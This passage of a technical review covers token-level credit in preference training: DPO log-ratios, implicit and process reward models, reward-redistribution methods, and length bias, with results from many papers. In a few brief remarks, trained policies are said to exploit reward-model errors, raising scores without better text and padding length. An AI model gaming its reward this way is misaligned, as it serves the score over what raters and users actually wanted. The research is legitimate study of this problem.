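In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to correct only the undesirable parts of each rejected response, using the preferred response as a guide. They then paired the corrected version, as the new preferred response, with the original rejected one. Ordinary DPO on these pairs raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 61.3% to 63.4% on question answering and from 48.3% to 49.1% on math.

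Part of the gain could come from GPT-4's better writing rather than the similarity of the pairs. In a control that helps separate the two, GPT-4 created the rejected response by making the preferred one worse, leaving the preferred text unchanged. With a modified loss that gives extra weight to the tokens that differ, question-answering accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 62.5% for the original pairs. Math accuracy did not improve (48.7% compared with 48.8%). Closely matched pairs seem to help in some tasks even without better examples.

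The edits also marked where the rejected responses went wrong, which let Jiang and colleagues examine the model's probabilities there. The first token of a faulty passage usually had a low probability, while the tokens after it had much higher ones. Once a sentence contains an error, the words that follow are often the natural way to finish it, so penalizing all of them equally would discourage some ordinary continuations.

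### Do the scores point to the right tokens?

The most direct way to test DPO's token scores is to plant an error and see whether the scores fall there. Rafailov and colleagues did this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. One post came from a job applicant who had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000, received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level position, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers changed the offer in a correct summary to 250,000 and the position to a management job.

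The token scores marked both errors and changed little elsewhere. The second error stood out even though the first had already made the prefix wrong. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can combine what it learned from separate comparisons, and they call for a larger study. Their evidence is colored text for a few examples, with no count of how often the scores miss an error or flag a correct token. An offer of 250,000 is also a glaring mistake in that context, and the test doesn't show whether the scores would identify the more plausible errors that models tend to make on their own.

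Jiang and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion from a prompt to put five numbers in descending order and give the first number in the new arrangement. DPO gave some wrong tokens, such as "13", lower scores but scored most tokens almost equally. Their own method, DPO-BMC, which combines the edited pairs with the modified loss, gave higher scores to important phrases such as "descending order" and penalized the wrong tokens more clearly. This evidence is as thin as Rafailov and colleagues', since it comes from a single pair, and Jiang and colleagues were proposing a rival method.

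They attribute the uniform scores to DPO's loss, which adds up the log-ratios and in their view assumes that every token contributes equally. A sum doesn't require equal contributions, because log-ratios with the same weight can still have different values, as those of "Paris" and the punctuation after it can. If DPO's scores are nearly uniform in practice, the cause must be the data or the training.

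On held-out pairs, DPO ranked the preferred response higher 72.2% of the time, and DPO-BMC 73.6%. Token scores can evidently look very different even when accuracy on whole responses is almost the same, so that accuracy is weak evidence of whether the right tokens get the credit.

Token scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* found that the highest-scoring tokens early and late in training overlapped by only 56%. Two random selections of a fifth of the tokens would overlap by 20%, so the early scores contain some lasting information, but a developer who relied on them would often select different tokens from those that score highest at the end of training.

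Some of the change in token scores is noise. At positions where the reference model was unsure of the next token, the scores varied much more between later checkpoints (the rank correlation between uncertainty and variability was 0.86). A large score can therefore mean that the token matters or that many tokens were possible there. Earlier research had found that DPO gives large scores to punctuation and line breaks, and *Se-DPO* attributes this to measuring too early. That explanation is hard to assess from the rankings alone, because although they grow more similar to the final ranking over time, this happens in any training run that settles down, whether or not it settles on the tokens that raters cared about. The paper also acknowledges that shaping means token scores are not unique, and it adopts DPO's log-ratio as a convention.

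Rafailov and colleagues' beam-search experiment, described earlier, tests the scores indirectly. Keeping five candidates produced a 10 to 15% gain, about as much as earlier research had achieved by guiding the search with a separately trained value function. Results declined with more than five candidates, even though the summaries grew longer and GPT-4, the judge, tends to favor long answers. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

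### DPO models as judges

Token scores could be individually unreliable and still have a useful sum. Researchers can check the sum on a large scale by using a DPO model to judge responses, scoring each one by the log-ratio of the whole response. They call a DPO model used this way an *implicit reward model*, while an *explicit* one has its own output layer for the score. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

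*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models using three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training distribution, the two performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model did better more than 90% of the time, and the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

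That difference of a few points affected later training. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model that had been through DPO once, had it write new responses, labeled these with one of the two reward models, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

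In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on responses to prompts asking whether the model agreed with various statements. The preferred responses were four ways of expressing agreement, and the rejected ones were four ways of expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned these perfectly. When the responses were replaced with paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

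That is far worse than guessing, and the way the two models compute their scores explains why. An explicit model bases its score on the network's internal representation of the finished text, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit model can raise a response's score only by making its particular tokens more probable. Since the probabilities at each position add up to one, making "I agree" more likely takes probability away from other openings, including "That's right". Making familiar phrases of disagreement less likely frees up probability for unfamiliar ones, so training can move the scores of paraphrases in the wrong direction.

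Razin and colleagues also analyze a simplified case in which responses are one token long and the internal representations don't change. They prove that an implicit model's accuracy on tokens missing from the training data stays at 50% no matter how long it trains. An explicit model can do better if the representations are well organized.

They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real datasets. The table shows average accuracy.

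| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (varied instructions) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (math) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Math from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Varied instructions and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

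Compared with the explicit models, the implicit models did worst when the task stayed the same but the wording changed. They were clearly better on math after training on UltraFeedback, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The math result complicates Lin and colleagues' finding that implicit models were weaker on nearly all unfamiliar data, though they tested only chat, instructions and summaries. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found a tie, whereas Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points on UltraFeedback. Differences in base models and training settings may account for this.

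A competing explanation is that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one. Their implicit model recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time but never produced one. It could do this because a response's score depends on the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. If training raises a correct response's probability from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion, the response scores 2.3 points with β = 1, but the model will still almost never write it.

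These tests all concern whole responses, and Razin and colleagues leave scores for intermediate steps to future research. But if an implicit model's total score depends so heavily on wording, the token scores that make up the total must depend on it too. A high score on a phrase may mean only that the phrase was common in preferred responses.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Token scores have a practical use in reasoning tasks. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, which normally requires a label for each step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* proposes training an implicit reward model on labels for whole solutions and scoring a step by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens. The developer gets step scores without labeling each step, so the paper calls the result an *implicit process reward model*.

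On MATH, a set of competition problems, this approach outperformed a strong baseline modeled on Math-Shepherd while using less than 1/38 of the training data. It worked with several loss functions, including DPO's. A version that learns from unpaired solutions, each marked right or wrong, improved results even with one solution per problem. Adding more solutions to each problem helped more than adding more problems. This fits the argument about coverage, because more solutions to one problem give the model more ways to separate good steps from bad ones.

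Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no further improvement. Those labels come from final answers, so they add little that is independent of the outcome. The result is consistent with Jia and colleagues' view that outcome labels already contain most of the information, but it doesn't show whether labels from people who had read each step would have helped.

*FreePRM* (2025) uses a much cruder method to get step labels from outcomes, labeling every step correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. A five-step solution that goes wrong only in the last step therefore produces four false labels. To reduce the effect of such errors, the method lets the model assign some probability to a third option, a buffer for steps whose labels are doubtful. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classifies both approaches as implicit, along with others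 that rely on a model's evaluation of its own steps or on consistency checks. These approaches assign credit in quite different ways, and only the log-ratio method has the link to an optimal advantage.

Good results on MATH don't establish that an implicit model finds the faulty step. A reward model can help select correct solutions if its total score is right, even when it gives low scores to the wrong steps. A stricter test uses solutions in which experts have marked the first error, as in the benchmark ProcessBench, and checks whether the scores drop at that step. Developers still have to interpret a drop, because the log-ratio measures how a step changes the chance of success, not whether the step is correct. If a correct early step leads into a method that the model rarely completes, a low score reasonably predicts failure, but it would be wrong to treat the step as an error.

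## Does spreading a response's score over its tokens improve training?

Token scores might speed up training even if they don't show exactly what the rater liked. Standard PPO assigns the reward model's whole score to the last token. Several methods divide that score among the tokens instead, and others build token scores into the DPO loss. Papers on these methods report faster learning or higher win rates, but some of the methods also change the goal of training.

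### Checking the totals

Adding up each response's token rewards shows whether a method has changed the goal of training. Suppose two responses score 3 and 1, and a method gives the first response's tokens 0.5, 2 and 0.5 and the second's 1, −1 and 1. The totals are still 3 and 1, so every policy has the same average reward as before. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and only the speed and reliability of learning can differ. If the totals became 2 and 4, training would favor the second response, and the policy could get worse even if the algorithm worked perfectly.

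*RED* (2024) shifts the totals only by a constant for each prompt, which is also harmless. It gives each token the change in the reward model's score when that token joins the text:

token reward = R(text up to this token) − R(text up to the previous token)

If each token's reward is the change in the reward model's score when that token is added, the intermediate scores cancel and the rewards sum to the score of the whole response minus the score of the prompt alone. This is potential-based shaping, with the reward model's score for the prefix as the potential. Standard reward models often score prefixes badly, which makes the individual rewards noisy, but these errors cancel in the total.

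In *RED*, each reward also depends only on the text up to that token. PPO needs this property because it credits a token only with the rewards from that token onward, which assumes that the token can't change earlier rewards. If a method divides the score only after the response is complete, a token's reward can depend on what follows it. PPO may then reinforce the wrong choice even though each response's token rewards add up to the right score.

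### Attention weights

A reward model is usually a transformer, which builds its representation of each token from a weighted average of information about other tokens. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the weights in this average, called attention weights, to divide a response's score among its tokens.

Their method, attention-based credit (ABC), takes the attention weights from the last layer, at the position where the reward model produces its score. It rescales the weights on the response's tokens to add up to one, then gives each token a reward equal to its weight times the score. If the score is 4 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the rewards are 0.4, 2.4 and 1.2. This adds little computation because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

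Since attention weights can't be negative, every token's reward has the same sign as the score. A wrong sentence in a good response therefore gets a positive reward, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

"Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" argues that spreading the score by attention weights leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it is a form of potential-based shaping. The potential it uses is the final score multiplied by the attention weights accumulated so far. The shaping proof requires a potential that depends only on the prefix, but this one also depends on how the response ends, which the prefix doesn't determine when the policy samples its tokens. In the experiments, however, the token rewards added up to the original score, which is enough to preserve the ranking of policies.

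### Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are segments of the response. The calculation adds the segments one at a time, records how much each one changes the reward model's score, and averages these changes over every possible order:

credit of a segment = average of [score with the segment − score without it]

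Suppose a movie review consists of the segments "The film was", "not" and "boring", and the reward model gives higher scores to praise. With blanks in place of missing segments, versions that contain "boring" without "not" score −2, versions that contain both score 1, and versions without "boring" score 0.

| Order of adding the segments | Change from "The film was" | Change from "not" | Change from "boring" |
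|---|---|---|---|
| The film was, not, boring | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The film was, boring, not | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| not, The film was, boring | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not, boring, The film was | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| boring, The film was, not | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| boring, not, The film was | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The averages add up to 1, the score of the full sentence. Shapley values always add up to the total score, and unlike attention weights, they can give a segment negative credit.

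The same example shows how PPO can reinforce the wrong word even when the totals are right. Suppose "good" scores 2 without "not" and −1 with it. In "The film was not good", the credits are 0 for "The film was", −1.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "good". After "The film was not", PPO compares a reward of −0.5 for "boring" with 0.5 for "good", so it reinforces "good", although that lowers the total from 1 to −1. Including the difference in the reward for "not" would correct this, but PPO leaves it out when updating the next segment.

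Cao and colleagues leave a fifth of the score at the end of the response in two of their three tasks. In the example, this shrinks the two rewards to −0.2 and 0.2 without changing their order. Their proof that the optimal policy stays the same relies on equal totals, so it doesn't rule out such reversals. The example doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of segments, and 20 segments have about a million combinations. SCAR reduces the computation by grouping tokens into phrases or sentences and using an approximation whose running time grows with the square of the number of segments. It also assumes that the reward model can score text with gaps in it. This is a strong assumption, because standard reward models are poor at scoring text that merely stops early.

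### Does redistribution help PPO?

Both papers tested their methods on three tasks: writing positive movie reviews using GPT-2, summarizing Reddit posts, and generating helpful dialogue using a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. For summarization, Chan and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter model and Cao and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter one. As a control, both papers included a *uniform* method, which gives every token an equal share of the score and so adds no information about which tokens mattered.

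| Task | Paper | Standard PPO | Uniform | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| | Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| | Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| | Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Chan and colleagues report the average reward during training, which reflects how fast the model learns as well as its final quality. Cao and colleagues report rewards on test prompts after training.

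On movie reviews, ABC reached standard PPO's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, its advantage over standard PPO was within the margin of error. In dialogue, the uniform method achieved most of ABC's improvement, so much of the benefit there came from spreading the score, regardless of how it was divided among tokens. Spreading can help because the critic has less left to predict once part of the reward has arrived, and the critic's error was much lower with ABC than with standard PPO.

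Response length also affected stability. When Chan and colleagues had GPT-2 write reviews of up to 160 tokens, standard PPO often became unstable, while ABC and the uniform method did not. But they didn't search extensively for better PPO settings, so some of the failures may have been avoidable.

Uniform spreading does not consistently improve training. In Chan and colleagues' tests, it beat standard PPO in dialogue but lost to it on movie reviews. Cao and colleagues reused the earlier paper's code for both tasks and found the reverse. The two papers used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

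All these results are scores from the same reward model whose score each method redistributes in training. They fairly measure how well training optimizes a fixed score, but a policy can raise that score without writing better text. SCAR's summaries scored 2.75 points higher than standard PPO's. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of that size predicts a win rate of about 94%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries in only 61.2% of comparisons. Much of the higher score evidently didn't correspond to better summaries, at least as judged by Gemini. In dialogue, SCAR's lead of 0.38 points predicts a win rate of 59%, close to the 56.3% it received from GPT-4 Turbo.

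Although the differences in the table are modest, an outside automated judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to standard PPO's 69.3% of the time. That comparison left out the uniform method, so it doesn't show how much the attention weights contributed.

### DPO's log-ratios as rewards

Zhong and colleagues proposed reinforced token optimization (RTO) in *DPO Meets PPO*. In *T-REG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe RTO as a two-stage method in which the developer first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO with that model's token log-ratios as the token rewards.

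In theory, RTO passes the test because the log-ratios of an optimal DPO policy preserve the total reward up to a constant for each prompt. In practice, RTO's totals include the DPO model's errors, including those on unfamiliar wording.

If PPO uses only these rewards, with the same reference model and β as DPO, its optimal policy is the DPO model itself. To go beyond that model, PPO needs a weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) or an additional reward. Halving β, for example, moves the optimal policy further in the direction DPO had already taken. Each response's log-ratio to the reference model doubles, apart from a constant for the prompt.

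RTO's developers argue that learning from a single score for a long response uses data inefficiently. In an extreme case, a response has 20 tokens with two options each, and only one of the million or so combinations is acceptable. A learner that sees only whether the complete response is acceptable may have to try most of them. If correct token rewards revealed the first mistake in each attempt, the learner could fix one token at a time and need at most 21 attempts.

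This reduction in samples applies to the search for a good response once correct token rewards exist. RTO first has to learn its token rewards from comparisons of whole responses, and those comparisons have to contain enough information for it to do so. Using fewer samples during PPO therefore doesn't imply that RTO needs fewer human labels.

Zhou and colleagues reran RTO on two models and got mixed results. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against its own, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder requests. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, RTO scored 63.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 58.6% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, RTO was slightly ahead on the plain win rate (68.7% to 66.9%) but slightly behind after an adjustment for length (67.6% to 68.9%).

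### Token scores inside the DPO loss

Zhou and colleagues' own method, T-REG, keeps the DPO loss and adds token rewards as a second training signal. The reference model provides these rewards through a pair of prompts, one asking it to improve an existing response and the other asking it to make the response worse. For each token of the original response, the developer compares its probability under the two prompts:

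token reward = σ(log [probability under "better" / probability under "worse"]) − 0.5

A token with a probability of 0.8 under the first prompt and 0.2 under the second gets a reward of 0.3. The additional loss term makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely, in both the preferred and the rejected response.

These rewards don't have to add up to a score that agrees with the preference labels, so Zhou and colleagues keep the DPO loss. The combined loss still has a different optimum from DPO's. A token can become more likely because the reference model associates it with better answers, even if no comparison supports this.

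In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead multiply each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a weight. To set the weights, they first train an ordinary DPO model and take its log-ratio r for each token. The weight is 1 + αr in preferred responses and 1 − αr in rejected ones, where α is a positive setting. They aim to strengthen the update on good tokens in preferred responses and bad tokens in rejected ones.

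TGDPO's weights give the same response a different total depending on whether it is labeled preferred or rejected, so no single set of token rewards could produce both totals. Suppose α is 1 and a response has two tokens with log-ratios of 0.6 and −0.2 in both the earlier DPO model and the model in training. Ordinary DPO gives the response a score of 0.4. TGDPO gives it 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.80 if it is preferred and 0.4 × 0.6 + 1.2 × (−0.2) = 0 if it is rejected.

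TGDPO's derivation also differs from DPO's. The terms that nobody can compute cancel between the two responses in DPO but remain in TGDPO, where Zhu and colleagues drop them because they don't depend on the policy. Dropping them doesn't affect which policy better fits the label for a single pair. Over a whole dataset, it changes how strongly each pair influences training, so the best policy overall can be different.

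Both papers trained Llama 3 8B on prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM selected the best and worst. The table gives win rates on the two benchmarks.

| Paper | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | DPO | 46.0% | 35.9% |
| | RTO | 47.2% | 37.6% |
| | T-REG | 51.1% | 40.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% |
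| | TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% |

Neither benchmark measures these gains with ArmoRM, the model that chose the training pairs. But the token rewards may not be responsible for all of the gains. T-REG gives its extra term more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Zhou and colleagues used a fixed weight, the results fell to 46.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.1% on Arena-Hard, about the same as DPO. With DPO's own log-ratios in place of the prompted rewards, T-REG reached 51.0% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 36.9% on Arena-Hard, so the prompts seem to help mainly with harder requests.

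For TGDPO, Zhu and colleagues took token scores from two DPO models with win rates of 34.8% and 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2, using training pairs selected by a different reward model. TGDPO reached 42.8% with the weaker model's scores and 43.9% with the stronger model's. They interpret the small difference as robustness, but it could also mean that the accuracy of the token scores matters little. Shuffling the scores among tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

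TGDPO seems to tolerate longer training. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard dropped from 30.4% to 17.9%, while TGDPO's stayed at 34.3%.

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) penalizes the few tokens in a rejected response that the policy has made much more likely, relative to the reference model, than the response's other tokens. Suppose the log-ratios of policy to reference probability for five tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0. The median is 0.2, and the median distance from it is 0.1. If the cutoff is three of these distances above the median, or 0.5, the method penalizes only the last token. This also changes the training goal, because the penalty applies on top of DPO's score for the whole response.

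TLRS-DPO won 73.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 62.8% for DPO. When Ji and Wan swapped the labels on 20% of the training pairs, TLRS-DPO's win rate fell by 2.9 points and DPO's by 8.7. On a subset of school math problems, accuracy rose from 72.4% with DPO to 80.7% with the full TLRS-DPO method. But a version without token-level scoring reached 75.1%, so about a third of that gain did not come from token-level scoring.

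### Are single tokens too small?

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, argue that token rewards contain too much noise and that a single score for the response hides too many differences. They write the total error for a response divided into K segments as

error = sum of (token's true reward − segment's reward)² + c²K

The first part is the error from treating different tokens alike, and the second is noise, which grows with the number of segments. Suppose four tokens have true rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and c² is 0.5. With one segment, whose average reward is 0, the error is 4.5. With two segments it is 1, and with four it is 2. Two segments are best here because they separate the good tokens from the bad ones with less noise than four segments.

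The formula assumes that each segment adds the same amount of noise and that the developer knows where to divide the text. Li and colleagues divide it wherever the token reward changes sharply, because punctuation can be misleading. In one of their examples, "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect", dividing at the comma would separate a false statement from its correction. They then train only on segments whose reward has the same sign as the reward of the whole response. Ignoring the other segments' rewards changes the totals. In comparisons judged by people and GPT-4, their method improved win rates by about 10 points, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose by 1.3%.

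Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, make a similar argument for sentences. Raters tend to notice whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, so dividing their judgment more finely may mostly spread the reward model's errors. Their method deletes single words from each sentence and uses the resulting changes in score to set each sentence's share of the total. A small network then divides that share among the sentence's tokens. If a response scores 4 and its first sentence has a 75% share, the network divides 3 points among that sentence's tokens.

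The totals match on paper but not always in the software, which calculates one advantage for the whole response and multiplies it by a weight for each token. The software limits how large the weights can get, so the weighted advantages don't always average out to the original one. Because the weights are never negative, a token in a response with a positive advantage can't receive negative credit, so a reversal like the one in the Shapley example can't occur within a single update.

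The evidence that tokens are too small a unit is mixed. With a high learning rate, ABC and SCAR collapsed to negative rewards in one illustrative run, while S2T-RLHF stayed stable. In the first 1,000 steps at the normal rate, the PPO objective changed between measurements by an average of 0.0013 with sentence-level credit and 0.0062 with token-level credit. But both figures had a spread of more than 0.02, so the difference is hard to interpret. Standard PPO fluctuated more than either, which counts against the idea that token-level credit generally destabilizes training.

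Chen and colleagues also compared the full method with a version that divided the score among sentences but not tokens. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the full method won 54.5% of comparisons and the sentence version won 35.4%. Dividing each sentence's share among its tokens evidently helped.

### Credit from people and from sampled continuations

All of these methods infer finer credit from scores or labels for whole responses, sometimes with help from a language model's own probabilities. Developers can also ask people to judge spans within a response, as Wu and colleagues (2023) did in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. According to Cao and colleagues, these labels led to better performance than labels for whole responses but cost much more to collect.

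Span labels can show things that redistribution cannot, such as whether a rater objected to the wrong birth year in a biography or to the missing birthplace. They don't have to add up to the response's original score, because they contain new information. But the training goal then depends on how the developer combines the labels. A rater may mark three small mistakes in a response and still prefer it to a flawless one that is less useful.

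VinePPO replaces the critic's estimate with the average result of several continuations sampled from the same point. If six of eight continuations sampled from just before a reasoning step reach the right answer, but only two of eight sampled from just after it do, the step's credit is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. This changes how PPO estimates the advantage but not the final reward, so the goal stays the same. The reward model or answer checker still has to judge only finished responses.

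These estimates are noisy and take a lot of compute. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, each estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates by about 25. Like Math-Shepherd's labels, the estimates depend on the policy that generates the continuations.

### Compute and independent checks

The number of training steps can be a misleading measure of speed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a step took 11.7 seconds with standard PPO, 13.2 with ABC, 21.2 with S2T-RLHF and 27.0 with SCAR. Every method ran for the same number of steps, so standard PPO could have run about 80% more steps in the time S2T-RLHF took. ABC adds the least time per step to standard PPO, so its faster learning is the easiest to accept as a real time saving.

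Cao and colleagues measured reward against computing time. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with token-level SCAR and 7 with the phrase-level version. The phrase-level version reached a higher reward than the alternatives in the same time, but the comparison used only one run per method. RTO and TGDPO both need a trained DPO model before they start, which adds computation that is easy to overlook.

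Developers of competing methods have run many of the tests, and they have reason to tune their own method most carefully. Some of the results are still encouraging. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, S2T-RLHF beat standard PPO by 58.1% to 28.4%, but its lead was smaller against ABC (50.9% to 31.8%) and SCAR (45.6% to 35.3%). This suggests that ABC and SCAR, both older methods, also improved on standard PPO, at least with equal numbers of steps. Ji and Wan found that T-REG beat DPO by 71.0% to 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

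Other results were not consistent across papers. Cao and colleagues had trouble reproducing the earlier summarization results and switched to different code for that task. Selective preference optimization trains only on tokens that a DPO model scores as important. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with Llama 3, it did no better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, scoring 45.5% against DPO's 46.0%, but in Ji and Wan's tests it clearly beat DPO, 68.5% to 62.8%. DPO's own scores also vary between papers. With the same Llama 3 model and similar training data, Zhou and colleagues' DPO baseline scored 5.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than Zhu and colleagues' baseline, a gap about as large as T-REG's improvement over DPO.

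## Should token scores be summed, averaged or discounted?

The partial return and regret models add up scores over time, and DPO adds up one log-ratio per token, so a longer response has more terms in its sum. Suppose we add 0.01 to every token's score. The total for a 100-token response then rises by 1 and the total for a 60-token response rises by 0.6, a difference of 0.4. If the two totals were equal before, the predicted chance of choosing the longer response rises from 50% to 60%.

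Adding a constant to every score changes both sums equally when two clips are the same length, so it has no effect on the labels. It does have an effect when responses differ in length. If raters tend to prefer longer responses for any reason, a model can fit some of the labels by giving every token a small reward, which makes length a proxy for quality. The constant also changes which policy is best, much as a constant reward per step in a gridworld can make an agent hurry to finish or avoid finishing.

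Even a small constant reward per token can make responses much longer. Suppose the reference model has a 2% chance of ending its response at each token, so its responses average 50 tokens. With a reward of 0.01 per token and β = 1, the optimal policy has about a 1% chance of stopping at each token, and its responses average 99 tokens. With β = 0.1, the reward for continuing outweighs the reference model's tendency to stop, and the policy keeps writing until it reaches a length limit.

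### Do DPO models write longer responses?

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on two datasets in which preferred responses were slightly longer on average. Preferred dialogue replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, while preferred Reddit summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β made the answers longer.

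They also checked how closely DPO's score for a response followed its length. The correlation was weak or absent on the datasets' own responses, but on answers written by the trained policy, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation. Park and colleagues conclude that the models exploit length on text unlike their training data. Some of this correlation is a matter of arithmetic, though. For text drawn from the policy itself,

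average log-ratio at a prefix = β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is never negative, so longer answers tend to have higher totals even if the policy has no preference for length. The doubling in length is better evidence.

DPO's effect on answer length varies widely across other measurements. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO lengthened the answers of a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model from 262 to 372 tokens but left those of Llama 3 8B Instruct nearly unchanged (421 and 422). In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO shortened answers from 1,254 to 921 tokens for one starting model and from 580 to 533 for another.

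The direction of length bias can depend on the labels. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), judges preferred the shorter response in 68% of the pairs they agreed on. After DPO, the median output was 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Balancing lengths across the whole dataset did not help, because DPO learns from each pair separately. Outputs stayed too short even when the two responses in each pair differed by at most 30 characters, because the colloquial style the judges preferred tends to be brief.

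### Is the sum to blame?

Lu and colleagues blame summing token scores as well as the labels. They made two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred response was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. A model trained with DPO on the first set averaged 51.0% on five benchmarks, while one trained on the second averaged 40.6%. With their corrected loss, the average for the second set rose to 49.7%.

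DPO clearly treats pairs with a longer preferred response differently from pairs with a shorter one, but researchers disagree about why. Lu and colleagues argue that a longer preferred response gets an inflated score and therefore contributes more to training. Yet DPO gives a pair less weight as the preferred response's lead in score grows. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, report the opposite, that pairs with a longer preferred response have a higher loss and so get more weight. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives a simpler explanation, that a longer response receives a larger update because the gradient has one term per token.

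A sum is still unbiased in principle, because under the optimal policy the log-ratios of a finished response add up to its reward minus the soft value of the prompt, however many tokens it has. The bias comes from what a model learns from limited data.

Reward models that give the whole response a single score can also have a length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school math problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise, but 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. A DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, picking the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Neither model adds up token scores, so no longer summing them would not necessarily remove the bias.

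### Charging for length

Park and colleagues' correction, R-DPO, keeps the sum. It subtracts α points per token from the reward that the policy should maximize, where |y| is the number of tokens in response y. The resulting loss is

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] + α|y₁| − α|y₂|)

With α = 0.01, the length terms account for the 0.4 points in the opening example, leaving only the rest of the rater's preference to the log-ratios. The derivation of DPO still works because the length term is part of the reward. R-DPO assumes that raters give the same bonus for every token, whatever the prompt, and that the developer does not want the policy to optimize for that bonus.

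With GPT-4 as the judge, R-DPO had win rates up to 20% higher than those of DPO models that wrote answers of the same average length. Those DPO models needed a large β to keep their answers short. At the same β, the two methods' win rates did not differ significantly.

A fixed penalty per token applies equally to padding and useful detail. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested R-DPO on MultiPref, a human-labeled dataset in which the longer answer is sometimes better. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the policy then favored the shorter response in pairs that differed in length, reversing the bias.

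### Taking the average

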